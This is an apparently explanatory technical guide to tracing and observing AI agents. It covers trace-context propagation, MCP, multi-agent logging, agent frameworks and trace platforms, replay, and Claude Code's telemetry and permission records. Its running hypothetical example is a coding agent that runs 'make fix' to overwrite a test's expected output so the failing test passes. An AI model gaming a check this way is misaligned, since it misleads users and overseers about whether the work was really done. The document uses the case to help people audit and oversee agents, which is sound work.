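When one program calls another over the web, OpenTelemetry's libraries by default pass on the trace identifier in the format of W3C Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. The caller adds a header named "traceparent" to its request, with a value such as:

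```
00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01
```

The first two digits are the format's version. The next 32 are the trace identifier, and the 16 after that identify the calling span, which becomes the parent of the receiver's first span. The final 01 means the caller has chosen to keep this trace. An optional second header, "tracestate", holds data for particular tracing products. A third, "baggage", comes from a related standard and holds other values a developer wants to pass along, such as a customer number.

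With the default settings, the receiving program uses the caller's trace identifier and follows the caller's sampling decision. If the header is missing, it creates a new identifier and starts a separate trace. This causes no error, because a program with no caller does the same.

A missing header also makes the two programs sample independently. If each keeps 5% of traces at random, both halves of a run are kept in only 0.25% of cases, or 25 runs in 10,000, and even then the halves are not linked.

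### Tool servers reached through MCP

With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), tools run in separate programs called MCP servers. Some servers run remotely and communicate over HTTP. Others run on the user's machine and exchange text with the harness through standard input and output, which have no headers. OpenObserve notes that developers can usually see only the harness's side of these calls.

MCP therefore puts the trace context inside the message itself, in a field named "_meta". The same method works for local and remote servers. If the example agent's shell tool were an MCP server, the request for "make fix" could look like this, adapted from the example in Model Context Protocol proposal SEP-414:

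```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "shell",
    "arguments": { "command": "make fix" },
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01"
    }
  }
}
```

Whether the server's span appears in the agent's trace depends on that one line:

```
Without traceparent
trace A   invoke_agent test-fixer
          └─ execute_tool shell        harness
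trace B   tools/call shell             MCP server

With traceparent
trace A   invoke_agent test-fixer
          └─ execute_tool shell        harness
             └─ tools/call shell       MCP server
```

When the server's work is recorded in a separate trace, the harness's span still shows that the call took four seconds. To find out what the server did in that time, an engineer has to look for a server trace that began at about second 14. If the server handles many agents at once, several traces may match.

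Version 1.39 of OpenTelemetry's conventions introduced a common vocabulary for both sides of an MCP call. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* lists the attributes with the prefix "mcp". The main attributes for an MCP call are:

| Attribute | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| mcp.method.name | The type of MCP message | tools/call |
| gen_ai.tool.name | The tool | shell |
| mcp.session.id | The session between harness and server | An identifier |
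| mcp.protocol.version | The version of MCP | 2025-06-18 |
| mcp.resource.uri | The address of a file or other resource the server provides | postgres://database/customers/schema |

OpenObserve points out that MCP tool spans record the tool's name in the same attribute as other tool spans, and that "mcp.tool.name" is not part of the convention. So one search can find a tool's spans from both the harness and the server. With a Go package documented on pkg.go.dev (2026), the developer supplies the method, tool and session, and the package creates the spans and passes the trace context through "_meta".

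Both sides also have to use the same name for the field that holds the identifier. The Model Context Protocol project warned in SEP-414 that some developers might write "io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent" instead of "traceparent", which would break the link. Agent Client Protocol, a project that connects code editors to coding agents, described the same risk for its own messages if one program writes "traceparent" and the other "otel.traceparent". According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the 28 July version of the Model Context Protocol standardized the names, which several libraries already used.

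A server may not use the identifier even when the names are fixed. Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, a page about the official Ruby library, explains that the library passes the values through unchanged but doesn't depend on OpenTelemetry, so the developer has to write the code that connects them to a tracing library. Strands Agents' *strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation*, from the documentation of an agent framework, describes how the framework modifies private parts of version 1 of the "mcp" package so that a server's spans join the agent's trace. Version 2 passes the context itself. The installed version of a library can therefore affect whether a trace is complete.

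The July version also made the server's spans more important. If a response breaks off during an HTTP call, the client can no longer resume it. According to the list of changes in Model Context Protocol (2026), the client must send the request again under a new identifier. If the server had already finished the first request, it may do the work twice. For a tool that sends refunds, the harness might record one tool call while the server records two refunds.

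Joining the MCP server's spans to the example trace still wouldn't show the change to expected_report.txt, because the server only starts make, which then starts the script. The OpenTelemetry blog, which published *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026), also has a request for help stabilising a way to pass the trace context through environment variables, which are settings that a process normally inherits from the one that started it. Make and the script could then receive the trace identifier, but they would still need their own instrumentation.

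### One agent calling another

When an agent delegates part of its work to another agent, the second agent also needs the trace identifier. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that lacked this link in November 2026. An engineer asks in ordinary language for a chart or a cost analysis, and an orchestrator agent divides the request among specialised agents through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google introduced in April 2025.

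The agents record their model and tool calls with software based on OpenTelemetry, but each agent writes a separate log. To follow one request, an engineer has to join the logs of all the agents that worked on it. Siddharth and colleagues note that passing the trace context over A2A would let engineers follow the request directly. Until then, an engineer may have to match entries by time and content, which becomes unreliable if two people ask similar questions at once or if several agents work in parallel.

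Joining the logs wouldn't fill every gap either. The system has six specialised agents, counting the orchestrator, but Siddharth and colleagues list only five as starting the recording software. They leave out the agent that generates schemas (descriptions of how data is organised), which carries out the second step of their example cost analysis.

Another agent recommends which of a company's traces to keep, and applies its recommendation after asking the user. A mistake could remove evidence about other programs as well.

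### Faults that researchers inject on purpose

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that keeps several agents in one trace. Developers mark the points in their program where a phase of work, an agent's turn, a message, a tool call or a model call takes place. When one agent sends a message to another, the tool can put the trace context in the message and restore it on arrival.

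The spans for sending and receiving a message each include the names of both agents, a short preview and a hash, which is a fixed-length code calculated from the message's text. Even a small change to the text produces a different hash, so a reader can compare the two hashes to check whether the message arrived unchanged, even if the trace doesn't contain the whole message.

The tool can also cause 14 kinds of fault at these points. For example, it can delay, drop or shorten a message, make a tool call time out, or replace the model's reply with a malformed one. The affected span stays in its usual place in the trace and gains attributes that name the fault and the rule that triggered it. This lets a developer compare a faulty run with a normal one.

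In August 2026, Seyedghorban and colleagues reported tests on two systems. The first was a small demonstration in which a planner makes one model call and sends its plan to a coder, which makes another. The second was ChatDev, in which agents with different roles discuss the design, coding and testing of a program. Each system attempted 30 programming tasks five times under each of three conditions, for 450 runs per system. The conditions were no fault, a one-second delay to the first model call of the planning phase, and a one-second delay to a message between agents. The researchers divided the extra running time by the length of the delay, so a result of 1 means a one-second delay made the run one second longer.

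| System | What the tool delayed | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Model call | 1.053 | 1.036 |
| Demonstration | Message | 1.295 | 1.390 |
| ChatDev | Model call | 48.1 | 13.9 |
| ChatDev | Message | 59.2 | 6.6 |

In ChatDev, one-second delays coincided with average slowdowns of 48 and 59 seconds. Seyedghorban and colleagues conclude that a small local delay can cascade through many later steps. They may be right, but the figures don't establish this, because the same task can run differently each time and they don't report how much the fault-free runs varied. A one-second wait doesn't by itself change any prompt's text. Some of the delayed runs may have needed more model calls, or slower ones, by chance.

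The demonstration suggests that chance may explain some of the difference. It has only two model calls in a fixed order, so delaying the message by one second should add about one second, but it added 1.3 on average. In ChatDev, the delayed messages had the higher mean but the lower median, which suggests that a few very slow runs raised the mean. Comparing the fault-free runs with one another would show how much of the difference is chance.

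These experiments tested only delays, so they don't show whether a reader would notice a dropped message or a malformed result. The tool also labels the faults it introduces, and a reader would see those labels in the attributes, so a stricter test would hide them. Researchers could also apply the method to the export pipeline by deleting known spans and asking engineers whether the remaining trace is complete.

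### Which gaps a reader could notice

OpenTelemetry's November 2026 article on missing telemetry notes that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that a system stopped reporting. In its example, events pass through several stages on their way to storage, and one transfer silently drops some of them. Every service stays available and error rates stay low, so the operator works from incomplete data without any warning.

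For a single agent run, the chance of noticing depends on what disappeared:

| Loss | Sign in what remains |
|---|---|
| The process stopped before the root span ended | The other spans name a parent that is missing |
| A tool span disappeared | The model's output contains a request with no matching tool span, if content capture was on |
| The library removed attributes above the limit | The span includes a count of the removed attributes |
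| A length limit cut a value short | None, unless the text visibly breaks off |
| A filter removed sensitive text | A placeholder, if the filter leaves one |
| An MCP server started its own trace | None in the agent's trace, but the server has a trace that begins with an MCP call |
| Sampling, expiry or a failed export removed the whole run | None |

Detecting the loss of whole runs requires comparing the traces with an independent count, such as the model provider's usage record. If the record lists 10,000 model calls and the backend has 9,400 model-call spans, 600 are missing, unless sampling explains the difference. *DETECTING MISSING TELEMETRY DATA COLLECTED FROM AN INSTRUMENTED APPLICATION* (Dasgupta, Vatsal and Khoiwal, 2024) describes techniques for detecting, measuring and locating losses in a multi-stage pipeline, including one that uses sampling and batching. Such counts can show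 how many spans were lost and at which stage, but not necessarily what the agent did in them.

The scripted runs that test an instrumentation can also test the pipeline, if operators send one through it at regular intervals. If the pipeline loses a random 5% of spans, an eight-span run will arrive incomplete 34% of the time, so an hourly run would probably reveal the problem within a working day. To detect losses that affect only very long prompts, operators would need a second script with a history as long as those of their real agents, because eight short spans would never reach the size limits.

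## Agent frameworks and trace platforms: the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangSmith, Langfuse and Phoenix

Most developers can use a tracer from their agent framework or an observability platform instead of writing their own. Their choice determines which operations produce spans, how much text the spans contain and which company stores them. The OpenAI Agents SDK is a framework (a library for building agents) with its own tracer. LangSmith, Langfuse and Phoenix are platforms that collect traces from many frameworks.

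### How each system produces spans

The OpenAI Agents SDK runs the agent loop itself, so its code can start a span before each model or tool call and end it afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Integrations and observability*, tracing is on by default in normal server-side use. The tracer passes every span to processors, code that runs when a span starts and when it ends. OpenAI's *Tracing module* explains how a developer can replace the existing processors or add one, for example to send a copy of each span elsewhere. Because processors run inside the agent's process, a fault in one could disrupt the agent, so OpenAI tells developers to keep them fast and have them handle their own errors.

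LangSmith is a product of LangChain, the company behind the agent frameworks LangChain and LangGraph. LangSmith records each step in these frameworks through callbacks. LangChain also provides integrations for other companies' frameworks and client libraries. Developers can trace their own functions by adding a decorator, a line above a function's definition that wraps the function in additional code. If a developer writes "@traceable" above a function named "shell", every call to that function produces a span.

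Langfuse's SDK is built on OpenTelemetry. Langfuse also accepts OpenTelemetry spans from other programs, so a Java program can send it spans without any Langfuse code. By default, the SDK sends only spans related to language models. Langfuse's *OpenTelemetry (OTEL) for LLM Observability* lists these as the SDK's own spans, spans with "gen_ai" attributes and spans from language-model instrumentation that the SDK recognises. If an agent's program has instrumentation for its database, the SDK won't send the database spans unless the developer changes the filter. This reduces clutter for someone debugging prompts, but the missing spans may be the only ones that record what the agent changed.

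Phoenix, from the observability company Arize, relies mainly on automatic wrapping, which leaves the developer's own code unchanged. When a program starts, a package replaces functions in a client library, such as OpenAI's, with versions that record each call and then carry it out. The packages use OpenInference, a vocabulary for AI traces that Arize maintains. According to the OpenInference project, the vocabulary complements OpenTelemetry and works with any compatible backend.

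### Units, types and sessions

The four tools have similar data models but use different terms. LangSmith calls a span a "run", so one agent run contains many LangSmith runs. Langfuse calls it an "observation" and uses "span" for one type of observation.

| | OpenAI Agents SDK | LangSmith | Langfuse | Phoenix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | Span | Run | Observation | Span |
| Types | agent, generation, response, function, handoff, guardrail, custom, and others for speech and MCP | llm, chain, tool, retriever, embedding, prompt, parser | span, generation, event, embedding, agent, tool, chain, retriever, guardrail, evaluator | LLM, CHAIN, AGENT, TOOL, RETRIEVER, EMBEDDING, RERANKER, GUARDRAIL, EVALUATOR, PROMPT, UNKNOWN |
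| Several related traces | Group | Thread | Session | Session |

A chain is a step that connects other steps, such as code that prepares a prompt. A guardrail checks an input or output against a rule. In all four systems, operations can nest inside one another, and the operations for a single request form a trace.

Developers have to group related traces themselves by giving them the same identifier. If the user in the example returns the next day and writes, "The total is still wrong," the agent's reply produces a second trace. Without a shared identifier, that trace has no link to the run that overwrote expected_report.txt.

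A span's type also affects what it contains. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a handoff span records only the names of the agent that passed on the task and the agent that received it. A guardrail span records only the guardrail's name and whether it was triggered, so a reader has to look elsewhere for the text it checked.

LangSmith limits each trace to 25,000 runs and rejects any beyond that. An agent that makes one model call and one tool call per round would reach the limit after about 12,500 rounds, or sooner if the framework adds chain runs. The trace would then lack the end of the agent's work, including its final answer.

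### Text capture and storage

OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out prompts and tool results unless the user asks for them, but most of these products include them by default. The OpenAI Agents SDK has a setting, on by default, that includes sensitive data such as the inputs and outputs of model and tool calls. LangSmith's integrations capture inputs and outputs automatically once LangSmith is switched on. OpenInference's packages also fill in each span's input and output, according to Arize's *OpenInference Span Kinds*. Langfuse receives whatever the sender includes, so a program that follows OpenTelemetry's default will send it spans without prompts or tool results.

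Even with capture on, the OpenAI Agents SDK exports only the response's identifier for a call through OpenAI's Responses API, according to the code in OpenAI's reference. A file of exported spans therefore contains the text of tool calls but only identifiers for these model calls. Their text is still available inside the program, and according to a comment in the code, other processors can use the input. A developer who wants an independent copy has to write or install a processor that saves it.

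The same code also drops some tool results. It exports a tool's output only if Python treats the value as true, so it omits zero, `False` and empty text. If a tool checks whether a customer has agreed to a charge and returns `False`, the exported span has no output. Someone reading the trace can't tell this apart from a tool that returned nothing, although the next prompt to the model should contain the answer.

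By default, the OpenAI Agents SDK sends its traces to OpenAI. If OpenAI were in a dispute about what one of its models did, it would therefore also hold the main record. LangSmith customers can use LangChain's servers in several regions or run the platform themselves. LangChain's hosted service deletes traces after 180 days but indefinitely keeps copies saved in a dataset, which is a collection of examples. This helps developers preserve evidence, but deleting a trace containing personal data doesn't delete any copies in datasets. Langfuse has hosting regions in the EU, the US and Japan, a separate one for US health data, and a version that customers can run on their own servers.

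ClickHouse, a database company, now owns Langfuse, and Dynatrace, an observability company, agreed in August 2026 to buy Arize, which makes Phoenix. Customers who run open-source versions of Langfuse or Phoenix can keep their existing software and traces whatever the new owners decide, while customers of the hosted services depend on those decisions. The Arize purchase also affects OpenInference, which Arize maintains. OpenTelemetry's vocabulary depends less on any one company because many companies contribute to the project.

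### The example run in two systems

Suppose a developer builds the example agent with the OpenAI Agents SDK. Another developer writes the harness by hand, calls the model through OpenAI's client library and installs only Phoenix's package for that library. With invented identifiers, the two records look like this:

```
OpenAI Agents SDK: one trace, eight spans
agent test-fixer
├─ response   resp_1
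├─ function   read_file   in: test_report.py   out: text of the file
├─ response   resp_2
├─ function   shell       in: make fix         out: "Done.", exit code 0
├─ response   resp_3
├─ function   shell       in: run the test     out: "1 passed"
└─ response   resp_4

Phoenix, client library only: four traces, four spans
seconds
 0–6    LLM   requests read_file
 7–14   LLM   input adds the text of the file     requests make fix
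18–23   LLM   input adds "Done.", exit code 0     requests the test
33–40   LLM   input adds "1 passed"               final answer
```

The SDK's trace has the same structure as the original example. It has tool spans because the developer has to register each tool with the framework, which then wraps it. In Langfuse's example, a small weather agent built on the SDK, the developer likewise marks an ordinary function as a tool, and the trace contains a span with the function's name and arguments.

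The Phoenix record has no spans for the tool functions because nobody wrapped them. Arize's documentation warns that the package records the model's request for a tool but not the function's execution, which happens in the developer's own code, outside the wrapped library. A reader can still find the request and the result in the model's messages, but can't tell how long "make fix" took, only that it finished within the four seconds between two model calls.

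The four model calls also lack a common parent because nothing recorded the loop around them, so each starts its own trace. The developer can fix this by creating an agent span around the loop and a tool span around each function. But if they wrap the function that reads files and forget the one that runs commands, Phoenix will show a tree with one agent span, four model spans and one tool span. The tree's shape won't show that the agent also ran two commands.

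As in the original trace, neither record includes the script that overwrote expected_report.txt.

### What a proxy records

A proxy, or gateway, is a server between the harness and the model's provider that stores each request and reply as it passes them along. To use one, the developer changes the address to which the program sends its model requests. This works with any framework and requires no wrapped functions. Langfuse has launched an AI gateway alongside its tracing product.

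In the example, a proxy would store nearly the same information as the Phoenix package does without tool spans. The proxy's record can be more accurate, because it captures the finished request, while a tracing library inside the program may filter or shorten the text it records. An investigator who suspects that a trace doesn't match what the model received could compare it with the proxy's record.

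But the proxy has no record of the agent's loop. If the harness runs two tools in parallel, the gap between model calls doesn't show how long each tool took. If the agent crashes just after a tool finishes, the result never returns to the model, so the proxy has the tool request but not the result. It also misses calls that a program sends directly to a provider.

When many agents use the same proxy, their calls arrive mixed together. Developers can separate them by adding an identifier to each request. Without one, an engineer could match calls by their text, because each prompt normally begins with the whole previous prompt. The four prompts in the example follow this pattern, so the engineer could reconstruct the run from their text alone. This method fails if the harness shortens the history, and it is ambiguous if several runs start with the same instructions and request.

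A gateway can also sit between agents and their tools. Wang and colleagues describe one that records which agent delegated an action and with what authorization. The gateway captures tool calls directly, but the agent has to send the delegation and authorization details.

### Spans that platforms drop or change

Some backends modify traces after receiving them. According to LangChain's *Trace with OpenTelemetry*, LangSmith's OpenTelemetry intake holds a span whose parent hasn't arrived, then discards it if the parent doesn't arrive in time. The default wait is 12 hours on self-hosted installations. The sender receives no error because LangSmith has already confirmed receipt.

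This makes a crash harder to investigate. In the earlier example of a crash at second 19, only spans 2, 3 and 4 reached the backend. A backend that kept them would show a broken tree containing the request for "make fix", but LangSmith would eventually show nothing. The same can happen when a developer sends part of a distributed trace to LangSmith and the rest, including the root, to another product.

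Langfuse keeps incomplete spans but fills in missing values. If a span has a start time but no end time, Langfuse uses the start time as the end time, so the operation appears to take no time. If span 5 lost its end time, the four seconds in which the script overwrote the file would disappear from the record. If both times are missing, Langfuse uses the time it received the span. It also replaces unknown observation types with inferred ones.

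Filters can remove much more. Langfuse's documentation includes an example filter for OpenTelemetry's collector that keeps only spans whose "gen_ai.system" attribute, the old name for the provider attribute, is "openai". If the example agent used the current name, the filter would remove all eight spans. Even with the old name, it would remove any tool span that didn't include the provider's name. Langfuse warns that such filters can leave traces incomplete.

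### What translation loses

Each platform has to translate other tools' vocabularies into its own fields. MLflow is an open-source platform for managing machine-learning projects, and its *Attribute Mapping Reference* describes a series of translators that process each incoming span. Splunk's *Langsmith -> GenAI translator emitter for OpenTelemetry GenAI* documents a package that instead renames LangSmith's attributes to OpenTelemetry's names, starting as soon as someone installs it.

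Renaming is enough when both vocabularies have the same concept. OpenInference's "llm.token_count.prompt", for example, corresponds closely to "gen_ai.usage.input_tokens". The difficulties start when one vocabulary makes a distinction that the other doesn't:

| In the source record | In OpenTelemetry's vocabulary | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| OpenInference: one model name | Separate requested and responding models | The translator can't tell which one the name refers to |
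| OpenInference: RERANKER, GUARDRAIL and PROMPT spans | No matching operation among those described earlier | The translator has to drop the type or keep it under a private name |
| OpenInference: input as free text | A list of messages, each with a sender's role | The translator has to guess the roles |
| LangSmith: "llm" | Chat or an older form of text generation | LangSmith gives both the same type |
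| LangSmith: no agent type | invoke_agent | The translator has to work out which run was the agent |

An OpenTelemetry span identifier has 8 bytes, while LangSmith identifies each run with a longer code called a UUID and attaches reviewers' scores to it. A translator that creates a new, shorter identifier has to keep the UUID as an attribute, or nobody will be able to match the scores to the translated spans.

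Some information is lost before a trace is exported. LangChain's mapping table puts the names of both the requested model and the responding model into a single LangSmith field. If the names differ, the field can keep only one, and converting the record back to OpenTelemetry's terms won't recover the other.

A translated record can also show a model's input as its output. OpenTelemetry's older format recorded a tool result sent to the model as a separate event, but LangChain's table lists these events as outputs. If the example agent used the older format, LangSmith would show the "Done." from "make fix" as output from the third model call rather than part of its input.

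Wang and colleagues found the same general problem in research systems that convert traces into a common format. Two records can have the same structure and type but mean different things, because each converter depends on rules written for its source. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers agree on the meaning of a message, a delegation or a change of state, as well as its name. The "gen_ai" prefix doesn't guarantee such agreement. An example in Splunk's documentation renames "my.custom.attr" to "gen_ai.custom.attr", which looks like part of the conventions but has no agreed meaning.

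Developers can avoid most of these losses by storing the original spans as well as the translated ones. They could also use OpenTelemetry's "gen_ai" names from the start, but Arize's *OpenInference Semantic Conventions* explains that Phoenix accepts these spans and displays them less fully than OpenInference spans. Arize recommends OpenInference for new projects because it is stable while OpenTelemetry's conventions are still in development, though it expects the two to converge. The recommendation favours Arize's own vocabulary, which is not completely stable either. Arize notes that its voice-agent package already uses two span kinds, AUDIO and USER, that are missing from the official list.

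### Reading and scoring traces

These products all show a trace as a list or tree of operations. In Phoenix, each span has an icon for its kind, which is blank if the span has no kind. A reader opens a span to see its input, output and timing. OpenAI's separate Agents API has a similar viewer that arranges the steps by conversation turn and shows each tool's arguments and, when available, its result.

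Readers first have to find the right trace. Phoenix's list of traces shows the input and output of each root span. If a developer didn't record these on the root span, the columns are blank even when the spans below it contain the full text. In March, Langfuse (2026) introduced a data model in which every operation is a row in one large table, and a trace is the set of rows with the same trace identifier. Langfuse's *Working with the observations table* advises users to filter by name, type or model and save useful filters instead of scrolling. A filter for tool calls named "shell" would find spans 5 and 7 of the example, along with every other shell command the company's agents had run.

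LangSmith can also flatten a whole conversation into a "trajectory", an ordered list in which each message appears once. This removes the repetition that makes agent traces so long. The example would shrink to the user's request, the model's three tool requests, their results and the final answer. But a trajectory doesn't show which messages were in each prompt. If the harness removed an instruction from the history halfway through a run, the instruction would still appear in the list, and the reader would have to check the individual model calls to see that the model no longer had it.

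Reviewers can record their judgements in LangSmith as tags and scores. Feedback can apply to a single operation, so a reviewer could give "make fix" a low score even if the whole run looked successful. The survey by Wang and colleagues also describes Agent Trajectory Explorer, a research tool in which people annotate traces. LangSmith's assistant, Chat, answers questions about traces, which may save time with long runs.

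### What "replay" runs again

In some tools, replaying an agent run only shows the stored events in order, without calling a model or running any tools. A replay of the example would show the request for "make fix", then "Done.", then the passing test. This is safe and gives the same result every time, but it adds no information beyond what is already in the trace.

A developer can also send a stored prompt back to the model, which repeats the model call without running any tools. The new reply may differ from the old one, because language models often choose words partly at random and the provider may have changed the model. If the model now asks to edit the rounding code instead of running "make fix", the developer learns that it could have done so the first time, but not why it chose "make fix".

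Other systems run the agent again from a chosen point. AGDebugger, one of the tools in the survey by Wang and colleagues, saves checkpoints of a multi-agent system and lets a developer edit a message and continue from there, which creates an alternative branch rather than repeating the original run. DoVer uses this approach to test explanations by changing a suspected message, instruction or plan, running the later steps again and checking whether the outcome changes. SymTrace keeps everything before the change fixed, so that chance differences in earlier steps don't affect the comparison.

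Re-running an agent from an earlier point gives stronger evidence of cause than reading its trace, but only if the tool restores everything the agent changed. An engineer who suspects that "make fix" caused the example's test to pass could go back to second 14, remove the command and let the agent run the test. If the tool restored only the conversation, expected_report.txt would still contain the wrong total from the first run. The test would pass without "make fix", and the engineer might conclude that the command had made no difference. If the tool also restored the project's files, the test would fail, confirming the suspicion.

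Files under version control are fairly easy to restore, but a sent email or an issued refund is hard to undo. Wang and colleagues note that irreversible actions, outside services and cost limit this kind of analysis. Developers can replace tools that take such actions or call such services with stand-ins that return the stored results, but a changed run may call a tool with arguments that have no stored result. The developer then has to invent a result or stop the replay.

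### What 16 research systems record

In their November 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues also compared 16 approaches to recording agents, using ten yes-or-no criteria:

| Question | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Where does it record? | Whole executions; individual model and tool calls; communication between agents or components |
| What does it record? | Context, such as the agents involved and their changing states; inputs and results; figures such as times, tokens and costs; reasoning; permissions |
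| How does it record? | From inside the agent's software; at an outside boundary |

The comparison includes the fault-injection tool by Seyedghorban and colleagues and the operating-system recorder AgentSight. It doesn't rate the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangSmith, Langfuse or Phoenix, because the survey covered research papers and excluded industrial documentation. Its results are therefore a guide to what researchers have built.

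Most of the approaches record individual calls and link them to the run they belong to. They record communication between agents less consistently. To meet this criterion, a record must show who sent a message or delegated a task to whom, as well as what each agent did.

Fewer of the systems record reasoning or permissions than record inputs, outputs and running times. A record counts as including reasoning only if it contains an explicit plan or rationale, so a prompt and a reply aren't enough. An agent's name doesn't count as permission information. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how easy the data is to obtain. Software can copy the text that passes through a function, but someone has to expose the model's reasoning or attach the relevant permission to an action.

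Product developers also cannot always see a model's reasoning. OpenInference can record reasoning text, but it also has attributes for encrypted content that only the provider can read, so a trace may show that a model produced reasoning that the customer cannot see. A research system named Watson tries to fill such gaps by reconstructing possible reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from recorded evidence because Watson infers text that the agent never produced.

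Different questions need different evidence, so collecting more data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Wang and colleagues propose experiments that remove one type of record at a time and test which analyses still work. In the example, removing the token counts would make the cost harder to calculate but wouldn't affect an investigation of the failed repair. Removing the tool arguments would hide the "make fix" command.

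The example's eight spans don't show whether the agent was allowed to change the test's expected output. The user only asked it to make the test pass. A developer could help clarify this by attaching a rule to the run, such as a list of files the agent may modify. To check whether the agent followed the rule, a reader would also need a record of the files that changed.

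## Claude Code and the Claude Platform: records from the user's machine and from the provider

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads files and executes commands through a harness on the user's machine. The Claude model it calls runs on Anthropic's servers. Both the harness and the servers can record a run, and Anthropic has offered OpenTelemetry tracing for both since October 2026.

### What Claude Code exports

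Anthropic's *Monitoring* documents the OpenTelemetry data that Claude Code can send:

| Data | Contents | Default time between exports |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics | Totals such as sessions, tokens, estimated cost, lines of code and commits | 60 seconds |
| Events | One entry for each prompt, model request, tool result, permission decision and so on | 5 seconds |
| Traces (beta) | Spans that link a user's prompt to the model requests and tool calls that followed | 5 seconds |

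Claude Code exports none of this data until someone sets environment variables to enable it, and traces need an extra variable. The data goes only to the address the customer chooses, although Anthropic separately collects operational telemetry about the product. The OpenAI Agents SDK, by contrast, sends its traces to OpenAI by default.

Metrics help with budgets but could mislead someone investigating the example run. One counter tracks how often users accept or reject edits, but only for the Edit, Write and NotebookEdit tools. The agent ran "make fix" through its shell tool, Bash, so the counter would stay at zero even though the run overwrote expected_report.txt.

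Events contain more detail. All the events that follow from one prompt share an identifier, so an engineer can collect them with a single search. Each event also has a sequence number, but the count restarts with each process. If a user closes a session and resumes it the next day, the numbers start again from zero under the same session identifier. Anthropic therefore advises sorting by time first and using the sequence number only to break ties.

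In a trace, Claude Code gives each tool call two child spans, one for the wait for permission and one for the execution. The example therefore has 14 spans instead of eight:

```
claude_code.interaction                     "Make the failing test pass"
├─ claude_code.llm_request                  stopped to request a tool
├─ claude_code.tool              Read       test_report.py
│  ├─ claude_code.tool.blocked_on_user      accept
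│  └─ claude_code.tool.execution            success
├─ claude_code.llm_request                  stopped to request a tool
├─ claude_code.tool              Bash       make fix
│  ├─ claude_code.tool.blocked_on_user      accept
│  └─ claude_code.tool.execution            success
├─ claude_code.llm_request                  stopped to request a tool
├─ claude_code.tool              Bash       run the test
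│  ├─ claude_code.tool.blocked_on_user      accept
│  └─ claude_code.tool.execution            success
└─ claude_code.llm_request                  finished
```

The extra spans separate the time a user spends deciding whether to allow a command from the time the command runs. If "make fix" took four seconds and the user spent three of them deciding, the command ran for only one. When a tool fails, Claude Code marks the execution span as an error but leaves the tool span above it "Unset", so a search for failed "claude_code.tool" spans returns nothing.

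Claude Code's span names don't follow OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI. Honeycomb, an observability company, tells its customers to rename the spans in the collector and to fill in the agent names and token counts that the conventions specify. Claude Code sets some of the conventions' attributes, but it records the provider under "gen_ai.system", which version 1.37 of the conventions replaced.

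Claude Code's input token count also leaves out cached tokens, which the convention includes. If 2,680 of the 2,750 tokens in the example's last prompt came from the cache, Claude Code would report 70. Anthropic tells users to add the cached tokens to get the convention's total.

### Turning on the text

By default, the export contains almost no text. In the example, a reader would learn that the user's prompt had 26 characters, that the agent used Read once and Bash twice, and how long each step took. For a shell command, recent versions also name the program if it is on a fixed list that includes git and npm, and otherwise record "other". Separate variables add the rest:

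| Variable | Text it adds | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` | The user's prompts, and also the model's replies unless the next variable excludes them | 60 KB for a reply |
| `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES` | The text of the model's replies | 60 KB |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | Shell commands, file paths and other tool arguments | About 4,000 characters of arguments per call, but shell commands in full |
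| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` | File contents and command output, in traces only | 60 KB for each attribute |
| `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` | Complete requests to the model and its replies, including the conversation history | 60 KB in events, or no limit if saved to files |

Someone investigating the example would need at least the tool details, because without them "make fix" is just a use of Bash.

Even with the setting for tool content turned on, Claude Code writes a tool call's output to the trace only if the call succeeds. The error types in Anthropic's documentation include "ShellError", so a command that exits with an error probably counts as a failure. If the agent had started by running the failing test, the trace would then lack the output that explained the failure. An engineer could still find that output in the next request to the model, if someone had turned on recording of raw requests.

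The raw requests are the fullest record but also the largest. Claude Code cuts values at 60 KB, which is about 15,000 tokens at four characters per token. In the earlier example of an agent that makes 200 model calls and adds 1,000 tokens each time, only the first 15 or so requests would fit. Claude Code marks each value it cuts and records the original length, so a reader can tell how much text is missing. A customer who needs complete requests can have Claude Code write them to files. The events then contain only the file paths, and someone has to collect the files before they are lost.

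### Who approved a command

Claude Code also records some of the permission information that most research systems leave out. For each tool call, an event records the permission decision and its source. The source "user_temporary" usually means the user approved only that call. "config" means Claude Code decided without asking the user, because of a setting, a rule or an automatic classifier. Anthropic notes that "config" doesn't identify which of these applied. If the user had told Claude Code weeks earlier to stop asking about make commands, the event for "make fix" would contain "config" but no reference to that earlier choice.

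Whatever the source, the event shows approval only of the command itself. A user who allowed "make fix" may not have known that it would replace expected_report.txt.

The permission step can also change what runs, because users can install hooks, scripts that run before a tool call and may rewrite its arguments. The decision event and the result event can then contain different commands, so an investigator should compare them. If the user rejected a call, it has a decision event but no result event.

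These records depend on the installed version of Claude Code. In version 2.1.311 and earlier, some sessions logged "safety events", which could include the number of network connections blocked by Claude Code's sandbox (a restricted environment for running commands). Later versions don't send these events, and no setting restores them. A chart that spans the change would therefore show blocked connections dropping to zero, even if the sandbox was still blocking as many as before.

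Administrators can set the export destination for a whole organisation, and Claude Code then removes conflicting destinations that developers have set. A project's settings file can't start or redirect an export, but it can turn off a type of data unless the administrator or the environment in which Claude Code starts has already set the variable that controls it. An organisation that relies on these logs should therefore set those variables centrally as well as the destination.

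The customer should also check which sessions its settings apply to. A settings file on employees' laptops doesn't affect sessions that run in Anthropic's cloud. When Claude Code uses a plain API key, its events identify the installation and the session but not the person, unless the customer adds a name.

### Session files
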